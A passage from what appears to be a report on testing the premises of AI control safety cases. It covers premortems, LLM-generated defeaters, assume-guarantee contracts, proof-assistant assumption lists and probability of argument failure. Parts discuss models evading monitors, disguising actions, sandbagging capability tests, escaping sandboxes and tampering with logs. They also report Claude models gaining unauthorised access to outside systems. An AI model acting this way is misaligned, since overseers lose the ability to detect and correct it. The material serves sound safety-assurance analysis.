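Researchers have tested few of these methods against a known set of missing premises, the test that would matter most here. The best-known experiments are on the premortem. Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found in 1989 that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain to happen. In a 2010 study by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, 178 people evaluated a plan for a flu epidemic. Those who held a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who listed its pros and cons or simply criticised it. Both results are encouraging, but the extra reasons may be wrong, and people can lose confidence in a plan without finding its real weakness.

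The evidence for STPA is mixed. Sardar Sulaman and colleagues (2019) analyzed a car's collision-avoidance system with both STPA and an older method that goes through the ways each component can fail. The two methods gave similar results. A 2016 RAND review found that US intelligence agencies had not systematically evaluated the structured techniques they teach, which include the key assumptions check.

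The case for using several methods therefore rests mainly on the different information they use. Negation and fallacy lists need only the text of the argument. A premortem draws on what the staff know, and STPA draws on a diagram of the system. In the running example, negating P7 wouldn't have revealed the midnight job, because that problem is unrelated to the sandbox's routes.

### Using language models to find defeaters

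All these methods take experts' time, so researchers have tried giving part of the work to language models. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to act as a safety analyst and list the defeaters for one claim at a time, without giving it examples or information about the system. They then compared its answers with defeaters that human analysts had already found in two safety cases. One covered the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, with 61 claims and 103 defeaters. The other covered a small drone's battery, with 6 claims and 20 defeaters.

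In both cases the model fully identified more than half of the known defeaters and partly identified more than a third. It missed 17 of the 123. Many of those 17 challenged an assumption that the claim left implicit, which is the kind of defeater this search is meant to find. For example, one claim about the collider depended on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might mislead the system, but the model's output took the premise as given.

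That result may not hold for current models, which are far more capable than GPT-3.5. When Gohar and Lutz kept asking the model about the drone, it produced five reasonable defeaters that the analysts had missed, including interference from birds, which do attack drones. It also produced repetitive and far-fetched ones.

Someone then has to sort the good suggestions from the bad, and experts disagree about which are which. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reanalysed a 2024 study by Viger and colleagues in which two safety experts had scored 171 AI-generated defeaters. The experts gave each defeater a score from 0 to 2 for how well it described the flaw, its location and the reason it mattered. Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by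 chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa ranged from −0.024 to 0.442. The lowest value came from scores for the reasons given in a car's cruise-control case, where the two experts agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters (56%). Kappa was negative partly because both experts gave the top score so often that chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement. They still disagreed on nearly half of the defeaters, so a company that relies on one expert to filter a model's suggestions may discard some that another expert would keep.

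Rohlinger and colleagues trained a classifier to do the scoring. It reached an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would mean that it always matched the experts' ratings. They trained it on defeaters that the two experts had scored alike, which were probably the easier ones. The classifier learned to predict whether an expert would find a defeater specific and reasonable. Determining whether the doubt it raises is justified requires examining the system.

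They also report an objection by Graydon (2025) that this line of research had redefined defeaters as hazards or failure conditions, which are different from flaws in an argument's logic. A bird attack is a hazard for the drone, and finding it is useful, but it doesn't show which step of the safety case was unsound. This suggests searching for both hazards and flaws in the logic, since a generic request for defeaters may not replace either a hazard analysis or a review of the reasoning.

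Models have also done broader review work. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) turned review criteria for safety cases into formal rules, used the rules to prompt four language models, and concluded that a human must stay involved.

A control argument assumes that the AI system may be trying to cause harm, so the company can't rely on that system to point out every gap. It can still use the system's suggestions, because a person can check each one. But the company learns very little if the system reports no more gaps.

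Later reviewers need to know where a defeater came from and what happened to it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and derives 16 criteria for documenting defeaters. These include how someone found the defeater, which version of the system it concerned, what risk remains after the fix, and what should prompt another review. The paper also recommends recording the challenges that a team rejected and its reasons. Ariane 5's reviewers had no such record, so they could not tell why three variables had no protection. The cards are still a proposal, and they have been tried on two case studies but not yet on groups of users.

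### Agents without a bounded environment

Most of the engineering methods assume that the analyst can say where the system ends and what conditions it will face. According to *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026), engineers usually draw a system boundary around the parts they are responsible for, then define an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which the system has to be safe. They usually consider only the system's intended use. Long, a doctoral student in safety assurance, doubts that these methods carry over to advanced AI. Long thinks anyone who tries to apply them soon meets unsolved scientific problems, the same ones studied in agent foundations, the theory of how intelligent agents work.

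Bloomfield and Rushby, who favour applying safety engineering to AI, accept part of this. They write that the developer of a general-purpose model typically doesn't know the environment in which people will use it, which makes hazard analysis difficult. They also warn that engineers often cause failures by drawing the system's boundary around the equipment alone and leaving out the people who use it.

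The fictional company can write down an operational design domain more easily than the developer of a public chatbot can, because its agent works for one company, on one codebase, through a list of tools. However, the agent stays inside that domain only if P6 and P7 are true, and the control argument was supposed to establish those premises. An aircraft can stray by accident into weather it wasn't designed for, but in a control argument the company has to assume that the agent will look for a way out of its domain. The company therefore can't limit its analysis to intended use.

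Long's objection therefore applies to some premises much more than to others. The company can list its tools, accounts and network routes, so it can search fairly thoroughly for gaps in P2, P6 and P7. P8, the premise that the agent's listed permissions and routes are harmless, is much harder to check, because one of those routes carries code that the company will later run. A reviewer would have to imagine every harmful thing that code could do, and the more capable the agent, the more the reviewer is likely to miss.

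OpenAI acknowledges a similar difficulty in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), which calls safety cases an aspiration. The company expects trouble making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. Westover is more pessimistic. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, and expects that commercial pressure would lead auditors to approve weak cases.

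If Westover is right, no search could make a premise list complete enough to justify running such a model. Searching would still help reviewers reject bad arguments, because one false or missing premise is enough to show that a conclusion doesn't follow. P9 and P10 were enough to show this for the company's monitoring argument, and finding them didn't require a theory of intelligent agents.

A company can also make the search easier by restricting the environment. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how nuclear engineers set limits on pressure, temperature and flow and enforce them with separate protection systems, so they don't have to track everything in the reactor core. The fictional company could let its agent return code only to a test system with no connection to live data, and have a person review each change before it goes further. P8 would then cover far fewer possibilities. The company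 would get its code more slowly, and its argument would need a new premise about how well the reviewer checks the changes.

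## Recording which conclusions depend on which premises

When the reviewer added P9 and P10 to the fictional company's premise list, someone also had to decide which claims depend on them. People fill in the list's "Dependent claims" column by hand and can easily leave something out. If the infrastructure lead later finds an unlisted route out of the sandbox, any dependent claim missing from the relevant row will still look sound. Computer scientists have worked on this problem for decades, because a machine-checked proof is of little use to readers who don't know which assumptions it depends on. Several of their methods also suit control arguments.

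### Contracts between parts of a system

Assume-guarantee reasoning divides a system into parts and gives each part a contract. The contract consists of an assumption about the part's surroundings and a guarantee of how the part will behave if that assumption holds. Jayadev Misra, Mani Chandy and Cliff Jones developed early versions for concurrent programs around 1980.

The company's monitor could have a contract like this. It assumes that every session reaches it (P2) and that real attacks resemble the red team's (P4), and it guarantees to flag at least 70% of attacks (P3). The logging service assumes that the settings running are the settings described (P1), and it guarantees that every session reaches the monitor. A simple rule combines the two:

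If one part guarantees G whenever A is true, and another guarantees A whenever B is true, together they guarantee G whenever B is true.

Here A is P2, which the combined system no longer has to assume because the logging service supplies it. The system still depends on P1. It also depends on P4, because the logging service's contract doesn't cover how realistic the red team's attacks were. Any assumption that no part supplies stays in the combined contract, where a reader can see it.

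The rule fails if the parts supply each other's assumptions. Suppose the logging service guarantees a complete log as long as nobody tampers with it, and the company relies on the monitor to prevent tampering. The monitor guarantees that it will prevent tampering as long as the log is complete. If the agent tampers with the log undetected and leaves it incomplete, both assumptions are false, so neither part has broken its contract. Together, the contracts establish only that the log is complete if and only if nobody has tampered with it, which is also true when the log is incomplete and someone has tampered with it.

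Misra and Chandy solved this by ordering the guarantees in time. The company would first show that the log was complete and untouched when the system started. It would then show that if both statements have been true up to one moment, they are still true at the next. By induction, they stay true. The second step is hard because it requires that no single action can both alter the log and hide the alteration. The company might achieve this by copying each action to a separate machine before the action runs. This kind of induction works for guarantees that nothing bad has happened so far, but not for guarantees that something will eventually happen, because two parts can each wait for the other forever without breaking a contract.

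Goal Structuring Notation forbids loops within a diagram, but a loop can also span two teams' documents even if neither document contains one by itself. Written contracts make such a loop easier to find.

### Tools that list a proof's assumptions

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. In Lean, a widely used one, the command `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name lists every axiom the proof uses, including those it uses indirectly. Most ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms. If an author has skipped a step with the placeholder `sorry`, an extra axiom called `sorryAx` appears in the list, even if the gap is in a minor lemma in another file. If the author used compiled code for part of the proof, the list shows that the proof depends on the compiler being correct. Rocq (formerly Coq) has a similar command, `Print Assumptions`.

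Because the computer works out the list from the proof, an author can't omit an axiom by forgetting about it. But the list doesn't include everything a reader needs to know. For example, the proof of the theorem "if the network never duplicates a message, the database stays consistent" may need no unusual axioms, but the theorem doesn't apply to a network that duplicates messages. That condition appears in the theorem's statement, not in the list. A badly chosen definition of "consistent" wouldn't appear in the list either.

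Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Its `dafny audit` command searches the whole program, rather than starting from one result, for assumptions the verifier accepts without proof, such as an `assume` statement or an unproved description of how outside code behaves. It also suggests how to deal with each one. A company would want both kinds of list for its argument. An audit would show every assumed premise, and a list for one claim would show which of those premises the claim depends on.

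None of these tools tests whether an assumption is true. The company could enter "the sandbox has no unlisted route out" as an axiom in Lean and validly prove its main claim from it. `#print axioms` would correctly list that axiom even if the agent were using an unlisted route.

In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, behave as specified. The project's website lists the assumptions behind the proofs. The hardware must work as described, the startup code and assembly code must be correct, and devices that can write directly to memory must be switched off or restricted. An engineer whose network card can write anywhere in memory can therefore see that the proof doesn't cover that machine. The original proof also assumed that the compiler was correct, but later work proved that the compiled program matches the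 C code on some processors, so users of those processors no longer need that assumption.

### Finding every set of premises that supports a claim

A control argument may offer several routes to one conclusion, and a plain list of premises doesn't show which of them have to be true together. Johan de Kleer solved this problem in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986). A truth maintenance system, or TMS, is a program that records why another program treats each statement as true. Earlier versions tracked only one consistent set of these statements at a time. De Kleer's version gives each statement a label that lists every minimal set of assumptions that supports it. A set is minimal if removing any one of its assumptions leaves the statement unsupported by the rest.

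The algorithm has four steps:

1. Give each premise a label that contains only the premise itself.
2. For each step of the argument, take one set from the label of every statement the step uses, and merge them. Do this for every possible combination.
3. Add the merged sets to the conclusion's label. Delete any set that contains a smaller set already there, and any set whose members cannot all be true.
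4. If the label has changed, repeat steps 2 and 3 for every statement that depends on it. Stop when no label changes.

For the company's original argument, with seven premises, this gives three labels:

| Statement | What supports it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring works | P2, P3, P4 and P5 together | {P2, P3, P4, P5} |
| Confinement works | P6 and P7 together | {P6, P7} |
| The agent will not do serious damage outside its sandbox | P1 with either monitoring or confinement | {P1, P2, P3, P4, P5} and {P1, P6, P7} |

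The last label also shows which false premises would defeat the claim. The claim loses its support when every set in the label contains at least one false premise. P1 is in both sets, so the claim loses its support if P1 alone is false. If P1 is true, at least one other premise in each set must be false, which gives the same 4 × 2 = 8 pairs as the company's formula. Any larger group of false premises that defeats the claim must contain P1 or one of these pairs, so P1 and the eight pairs are all the minimal ways the argument can fail.

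The company has since changed its argument. Only confinement can still support the main claim, because P3 now allows for missed attacks. Confinement also depends on P8, the premise that the agent's listed permissions and routes are harmless. The main claim's label has therefore shrunk to one set, {P1, P6, P7, P8}, and the claim loses its support if any of those four premises fails.

A weaker claim, that the safeguards would stop most attempts at serious damage, can rest on either line of defence. Its label contains {P1, P2, P3, P4, P5, P9, P10} and {P1, P6, P7, P8}. The failure of P1 alone still defeats this claim because P1 is in both sets. The claim also fails if one other premise from each set fails, which gives 6 × 3 = 18 possible pairs. Unlike the stronger claim, it is still supported if only P7 fails, even though the company's safeguards are the same for both claims.

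Updating the labels is easy when a check refutes a premise. If an engineer finds an unlisted route out of the sandbox, the company deletes every set that contains P7. This leaves the main claim with an empty label, so the company has to withdraw it, but the weaker claim keeps its monitoring set. A claim with an empty label may still be true, because the agent might do no damage for reasons nobody has written down, but the company no longer has an argument for it.

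Labels can become very long, since even 12 premises can in principle produce 924 minimal sets. Most control arguments offer only a few alternatives, so their labels should stay short. A more serious problem is that paired failures look like coincidences even when they have a common cause. For example, one engineer's mistake in a shared configuration file could stop sessions from reaching the monitor and also open a route out of the sandbox. P2 and P7 would then fail together, but the label doesn't show this connection unless someone adds the shared file as a premise.

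### Where formally verified software has failed

*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) observes that engineers disagree about how practical machine-checked proofs are outside a few expensive projects. Studying software that already has such proofs can show where a carefully checked argument goes wrong.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each runs on several machines that have to keep their data in agreement. The researchers reviewed and tested the code and found 16 bugs. Some could crash a server or return wrong results to users, and some invalidated the guarantees the proofs were supposed to provide.

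Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the tools that checked the proofs. One of those two bugs let the tool report success after the underlying prover had crashed. The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, although they spent more than eight months looking specifically for them. Faria (2017) stressed this point in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, because the paper's abstract could leave the wrong impression.

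All 16 bugs came from false assumptions that the verified parts relied on. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, lists sources of such assumptions. A verified system still needs an operating system to send its messages and a verifier to check its proofs, and its specification may guarantee too little or too much. For instance, readers may assume that a system never carries out the same request twice when its specification allows repeats.

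The study covers only three research systems, and a search that finds no protocol bugs doesn't prove there are none. Evidence from compilers supports the same conclusion, though. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. CompCert was the only compiler they tested whose core showed no errors, despite about six years of processor time. That core has a machine-checked proof, and they did find errors in parts of CompCert that the proof didn't cover.

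Fonseca and colleagues concluded that the false assumptions concerned a small part of the unverified code, mostly at its interfaces with verified code. They built a testing toolkit for those interfaces that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The fictional company's system has similar interfaces between different teams' safeguards. The coding tool passes sessions to the log, the log passes them to the monitor, and the monitor passes alerts to a reviewer. Each team may have checked its own part thoroughly without anyone checking the interfaces.

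There is also a gap between a verified design and the code programmers write from it by hand. Raft, a method for keeping several machines in agreement, has a formal specification of its core design. In *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, Antithesis, which sells software testing, found that programs based on Raft are only as sound as their programmers' assumptions, however sound the design is. It also credits the specification with preventing many more bugs. P7 has the same weakness, because the company's evidence for it is the sandbox's design document, and the sandbox the agent runs in may differ from that design.

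### Claim 1 in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Published risk reports are much less formal than these proofs, but a reader can still trace what their conclusions depend on. This is easier in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which divides its assessment of misalignment into eight numbered claims. The assessment covers cases where Claude Mythos 5, or a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2, has powerful access and might deliberately undermine an organisation, for example by altering the results of safety research.

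Anthropic divides the main risk into three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind the company already has reason to expect. Unknown pervasive misalignment would appear across a wide range of situations, and unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in narrow ones that tests might miss. For each kind, the company estimates

risk = probability × harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

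and then adds the three results. Claims 2 to 6 give reasons for thinking that particular factors are low. Claims 7 and 8 cover what is left, namely harm by routes that Anthropic hasn't listed and misalignment that someone has engineered on purpose.

Claim 1 isn't a factor in the formula. It states that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, by which Anthropic means the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate models and limit harm. Claims 2 to 6 all need it to some degree:

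| Claim | What Anthropic concludes | Why the conclusion needs Claim 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The misbehaviour Anthropic has seen is a fair guide only if models aren't hiding worse |
| 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Nobody has seen it, which is reassuring only if models couldn't have concealed it |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | As for Claim 3, though the evidence is weaker because the behaviour would be rarer |
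| 5 | Safeguards would probably limit catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring has to catch at least one of a model's attempts |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to limit catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Monitoring has to work against a model that earlier tests wrongly cleared |

According to thezvi's newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic concedes near the end of its assessment that many of the other claims would fail if models had strong covert capabilities. Claim 1 therefore plays much the same role in this argument as P1 does in the fictional company's.

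Claims 2 to 4 are mostly about whether the models are trustworthy, and Claims 5 and 6 are about control. Both groups rely on Claim 1, an inability claim, which is surprising because they belong to different kinds of safety argument. If the groups were independent, a model that turned out to be untrustworthy would still face effective safeguards. A control argument is supposed to hold even if the model tries its best to cause harm, but this one holds only if the model is not very good at evading oversight when it tries.

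In part of Claim 5, Anthropic reasons that a harmful model would probably make several attempts, that many would happen where monitoring operates, that monitoring would catch at least one, and that staff would then act. The chance of catching at least one depends heavily on the model's abilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes 10 attempts and monitoring has an independent 20% chance of catching each one. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the model can disguise its actions well enough to reduce the chance per attempt to 2%, the overall chance falls to about 18%. If it can also choose when to act and needs only three attempts, the overall chance is about 6%.

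If models could hide their behaviour, Claim 3 would lose some but not all of its support. Two of its four sub-claims, on experience with earlier models (3.1) and the alignment assessment of the current ones (3.4), each lead Anthropic to call severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely". Both rely heavily on observed model behaviour, so they would provide little support. The other two, on experiments with deliberately harmful training (3.2) and an examination of the actual training process (3.3), each support only "somewhat unlikely". These rely partly on how Anthropic trains its models, so they would still provide some support. A reader could then conclude little more than "somewhat unlikely", whereas Claim 3 as a whole is that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

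These effects also multiply. Suppose the probability of pervasive misalignment is 1% and safeguards would fail to prevent 30% of the harm. If Claim 1 is false, both estimates rise, say to 10% and 90%. The risk, which is their product, is then 30 times as high. Revising only the probability would give a tenfold increase.

De Kleer's algorithm can't produce these results by itself, because it deals with premises that either support a conclusion or don't. Anthropic's claims are matters of degree, and several weak reasons may together make a fairly strong one. A reader can still use the labels to see which reasons would no longer hold if Claim 1 were false, and then judge the reasons that remain.

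Claims 5 and 7 may also depend on each other. Claim 5 includes an argument that Anthropic would detect a model that copied itself out of the company or set itself up secretly inside it, and thezvi reports that this argument refers the reader to Claim 7. Claim 7 holds that Anthropic has considered the important routes to harm, supported in part by the case that each listed route is either unlikely or would meet effective safeguards. If that case relies on Claim 5 for these two routes, the reasoning is circular and neither claim supports the other.

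Claim 1 rests on tests that, by thezvi's summary, indicate the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and picking the right moments to misbehave. But a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise such a test and do badly on purpose. To rely on the results, Anthropic has to assume that its models can't fake their results on these particular tests, which is close to assuming Claim 1. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. thezvi still thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now.

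Claims 2 to 4 depend on Claim 1 and on a second premise, that the company's searches would find what the models leave visible. Even if Claim 1 is true, having seen no severe misalignment doesn't show that there is none unless someone has looked in the right places. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case among them. The evidence was in the company's own records, so the models didn't need covert capabilities for it to go unnoticed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious, which is good evidence about this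 kind of incident.

The incidents have already affected Anthropic's conclusions. According to thezvi, the company reasons that Claims 1 to 6 make the risk from the three kinds of misalignment very low, but it rated the risk "low" rather than very low because it had become less certain. Anthropic referred to the same uncertainty in its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the new models' abilities and risks.

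Claim 1 also needs a date, because the assessment covers events up to 15 July 2026 and newer models may be better at evading oversight. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. Recent models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what their reasoning shows. In simulated escapes from weak sandboxes, they also more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. Three of the four weaknesses behind Claim 1 are therefore shrinking across the industry. Anthropic can't apply the claim to a later model without new tests, though AISI's findings don't refute it for Mythos 5 and Model 2.

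Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who have only the report can trace whether Claims 2 to 6 follow from Claim 1, but they have to rely on Anthropic's description of the test results behind Claim 1.

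## Deciding which premises to test first

The fictional company has verified only two of the twelve premises now on its list. It can't test the other ten all at once, so it has to choose an order. It needs to consider both how doubtful each premise is and how much its conclusion depends on that premise, which it can estimate with some simple probability. Even the most doubtful premise may matter little if another line of defence can make up for its failure.

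### How doubt adds up

Suppose an argument needs several premises to be true together. If they are independent, so that learning whether one is true tells us nothing about the others, the chance that they all hold is the product of their separate chances:

P(all hold) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If ten independent premises each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

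Premises about one company's machines are rarely independent, but a second rule works without independence. The doubt about a premise is the chance that it is false, or 1 − p. The chance that at least one premise is false can't be greater than the sum of the doubts, so

P(all hold) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

For the ten premises, this guarantees at least a 50% chance that all are true. The chance is that low only if no two premises are ever false together, and it rises to 95% if they are always false together.

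The company's original argument had seven premises and two lines of defence. Suppose its engineers give P1 a probability of 0.90, P2 0.95, P3 0.90, P4 0.80, P5 0.90, P6 0.95 and P7 0.90. These numbers are invented. Assuming independence, the calculation has four steps:

1. Monitoring needs P2 to P5, so it holds with probability 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.616.
2. Confinement needs P6 and P7, so it holds with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.
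3. At least one of them holds with probability 1 − (0.384 × 0.145) ≈ 0.944.
4. The claim also needs P1, so the argument supports it with probability 0.90 × 0.944 ≈ 0.85.

The 0.85 is only the chance that the argument supports the claim, which could be true even if the argument failed.

The table shows how this figure would change if a test raised confidence in one premise to 0.99, or refuted that premise.

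| Premise | Probability now | Support for the claim if the premise rises to 0.99 | Support if a test refutes the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P1.** The settings are as described | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0 |
| **P7.** The sandbox has no unlisted route out | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| **P4.** The test attacks are realistic | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| **P6.** The agent holds only its listed permissions | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
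| **P3.** The monitor flags harmful sessions | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| **P5.** Someone acts on a flag in time | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| **P2.** Every session reaches the monitor | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

P1 comes first, although the company doubts P4 twice as much. Both lines of defence depend on P1, but only monitoring depends on P4, and confinement often works when monitoring doesn't. P7 also comes before P4, because confinement is the stronger line and the claim depends on it more.

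If the company can't assume independence, the argument guarantees a probability of only 0.75. That figure comes from P1, P6 and P7 alone, whose doubts add up to 0.25. Monitoring doesn't raise the figure, because monitoring might fail in exactly the cases where confinement fails.

The order changes if an argument has only one line of defence. The company's main claim now depends on P1, P6, P7 and P8, where P8 is the premise that the agent's listed permissions and routes are harmless. If the engineers give P8 a probability of 0.70, the product of the four probabilities is about 0.54. Raising P1 to 0.99 would increase it to 0.59, while raising P8 to 0.99 would increase it to 0.76. When the claim needs every premise, the most doubtful one is the first to test.

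### The chance that the argument is wrong

Developers sometimes want to claim that a risk is extremely small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a claim needs special care. A calculated risk applies only if the argument behind it is sound, so the full risk has two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound)

The vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The second part alone is then one in a million, so the risk is about a thousand times the reported figure.

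The effect is larger for the fictional company. Suppose it calculates a one in a million chance of serious damage if its original argument is sound, and guesses a 1% chance if it isn't. The argument is unsound with probability 0.15, so the overall risk is about 0.15 × 0.01, or 1 in 670. Improving the safeguards until the calculated risk was one in a billion would barely change this figure, but raising confidence in P1 to 0.99 would reduce it to about 1 in 1,500. The company therefore gains far more from checking its premises than from lowering the calculated risk.

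Even the 0.15 is too low, because it covers only the seven premises on the original list. The company later found that its argument also needed P8, P9 and P10, which it could not have discovered from calculations on the first seven.

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often careful arguments are wrong. One estimate, based on medical journals, was that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat this as a minimum, since many serious errors never lead to retraction. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

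"Probing the Improbable" divides errors into those in the theory, those in the model built from it and those in the calculation. Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test, exploded with a force of 15 megatons when its designers had predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The company made a similar error when it left out premise P8, although it combined its other premises correctly.

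One of their examples is a safety argument for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Physicists had calculated that the chance of it producing a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The argument turned out to be flawed because it relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions, and nobody would be alive to observe it if their own planet hadn't survived. Two researchers noticed and corrected this after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

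One objection is that doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that when the calculated figure is one in a billion, almost any other plausible figure is higher. This matters much less for a moderate risk, which the correction might change from 10% to 10.001%. A harder problem is that nobody has good evidence for P(harm | unsound). The company's 1% is a guess, and the result is proportional to it. The formula can therefore show that a tiny calculated risk isn't credible, but not what the risk actually is.

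### What a second line of argument adds

A natural remedy is to support the claim with two different arguments, in case one fails. The safety case for the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had two such "legs". One was based on how engineers had developed the software, and the other on direct examination of the finished product.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, worked out how much a second leg can add. They start with one leg that rests on some evidence and an assumption. Let a be the doubt that remains if the assumption is true, and let p be the chance that the assumption is false. If they pessimistically treat the claim as false whenever the assumption is false, the total doubt is at most

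a × (1 − p) + p

More evidence of the same kind reduces a but leaves p unchanged. If the company staged 2,000 attacks instead of 200, it would know no more about whether the attacks resemble what a model would do, so testing P4 requires a different kind of evidence.

Suppose a and p are both 0.1. One leg then gives 81% confidence. With a second leg of the same strength, the result depends on how often both assumptions are false together:

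| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89.1% |
| 0.05 | 85.5% |
| 0.10 | 81% |

In the last row, the two assumptions always fail together, so the second leg adds nothing. Bloomfield and Littlewood also cautiously assume that two good legs are no better than one, so none of these figures exceeds 90%. If two good legs made the claim certain, independent assumptions would give 97.2%, though Bloomfield and Littlewood consider this perhaps unrealistically optimistic.

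The monitoring and confinement legs both depend on P1. If each had its own version of P1, with an independent 0.90 chance of being true, the argument would support the claim with a probability of about 0.90 instead of 0.85. Because they share P1, the probability can't rise above 0.90 until the company learns more about P1, however good the monitor and the sandbox become.

Using different teams or methods doesn't guarantee independence. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite research showing that for more than a century physicists were overconfident about how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light, even though many groups checked one another's work.

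Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied two legs with a less obvious connection. One leg was a series of tests that the software never failed, and the other was a formal check that the software met its specification. The tests relied on an oracle, which decides whether each result is correct, and an error in the specification can carry over into the oracle. In one example, where a wrong specification meant about a 29% chance of a wrong oracle, each leg alone left a doubt of 0.12. Multiplying the two doubts would give 0.014, but their model gave 0.045. In another example, where the chance was 50%, the tests alone left a doubt of 0.074, and adding the formal check reduced it only to 0.062.

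Littlewood and Wright also found that a favorable result can lower confidence. In an extreme example, successful tests raised confidence in the software from 0.80 to 0.9996, and a successful formal check then reduced it to 0.967. In their model, any software would pass a check against a wrong specification, while software with even a slight fault would almost never pass against a correct one. Since flawless software was very unlikely in this example, a pass suggested that the specification was wrong. They doubted that real experts would hold some of the beliefs this example needs, but the reasoning still applies to a monitor that flags all 200 staged attacks. The monitor may be excellent, or the attacks may have been too easy, so a perfect score could be a reason to test P4 sooner.

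### Measuring confidence in AI safety cases

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and colleagues tried this arithmetic on part of a safety case that made an inability argument about cyberattacks. This part was the claim that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It had seven components, three claims supported by evidence and four side-claims about whether the evidence and reasoning were adequate.

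With illustrative probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9 for the seven components, the product rule gave the claim a confidence of about 0.17, and summing the doubts gave a lower bound of zero. Reaching 95% under either rule would require a confidence of about 99.3% in each component. Barrett and colleagues expected this to be very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about future events, and a complete safety case has many more than seven components.

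They also suggested producing the probabilities with the Delphi method, in which a group of experts makes estimates and revises them after seeing one another's answers. Barrett and colleagues gave the experts' role to language models so that outsiders could repeat the process and inspect the reasoning. This would make the estimates easier to check, but the models could repeatedly converge on a wrong number.

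Their procedure for deciding which defeaters to investigate first has three steps:

1. Start with defeaters that challenge the argument's logic.
2. Next, take those that would require the widest changes to the system or the argument if they proved correct, because such changes could waste work already done elsewhere.
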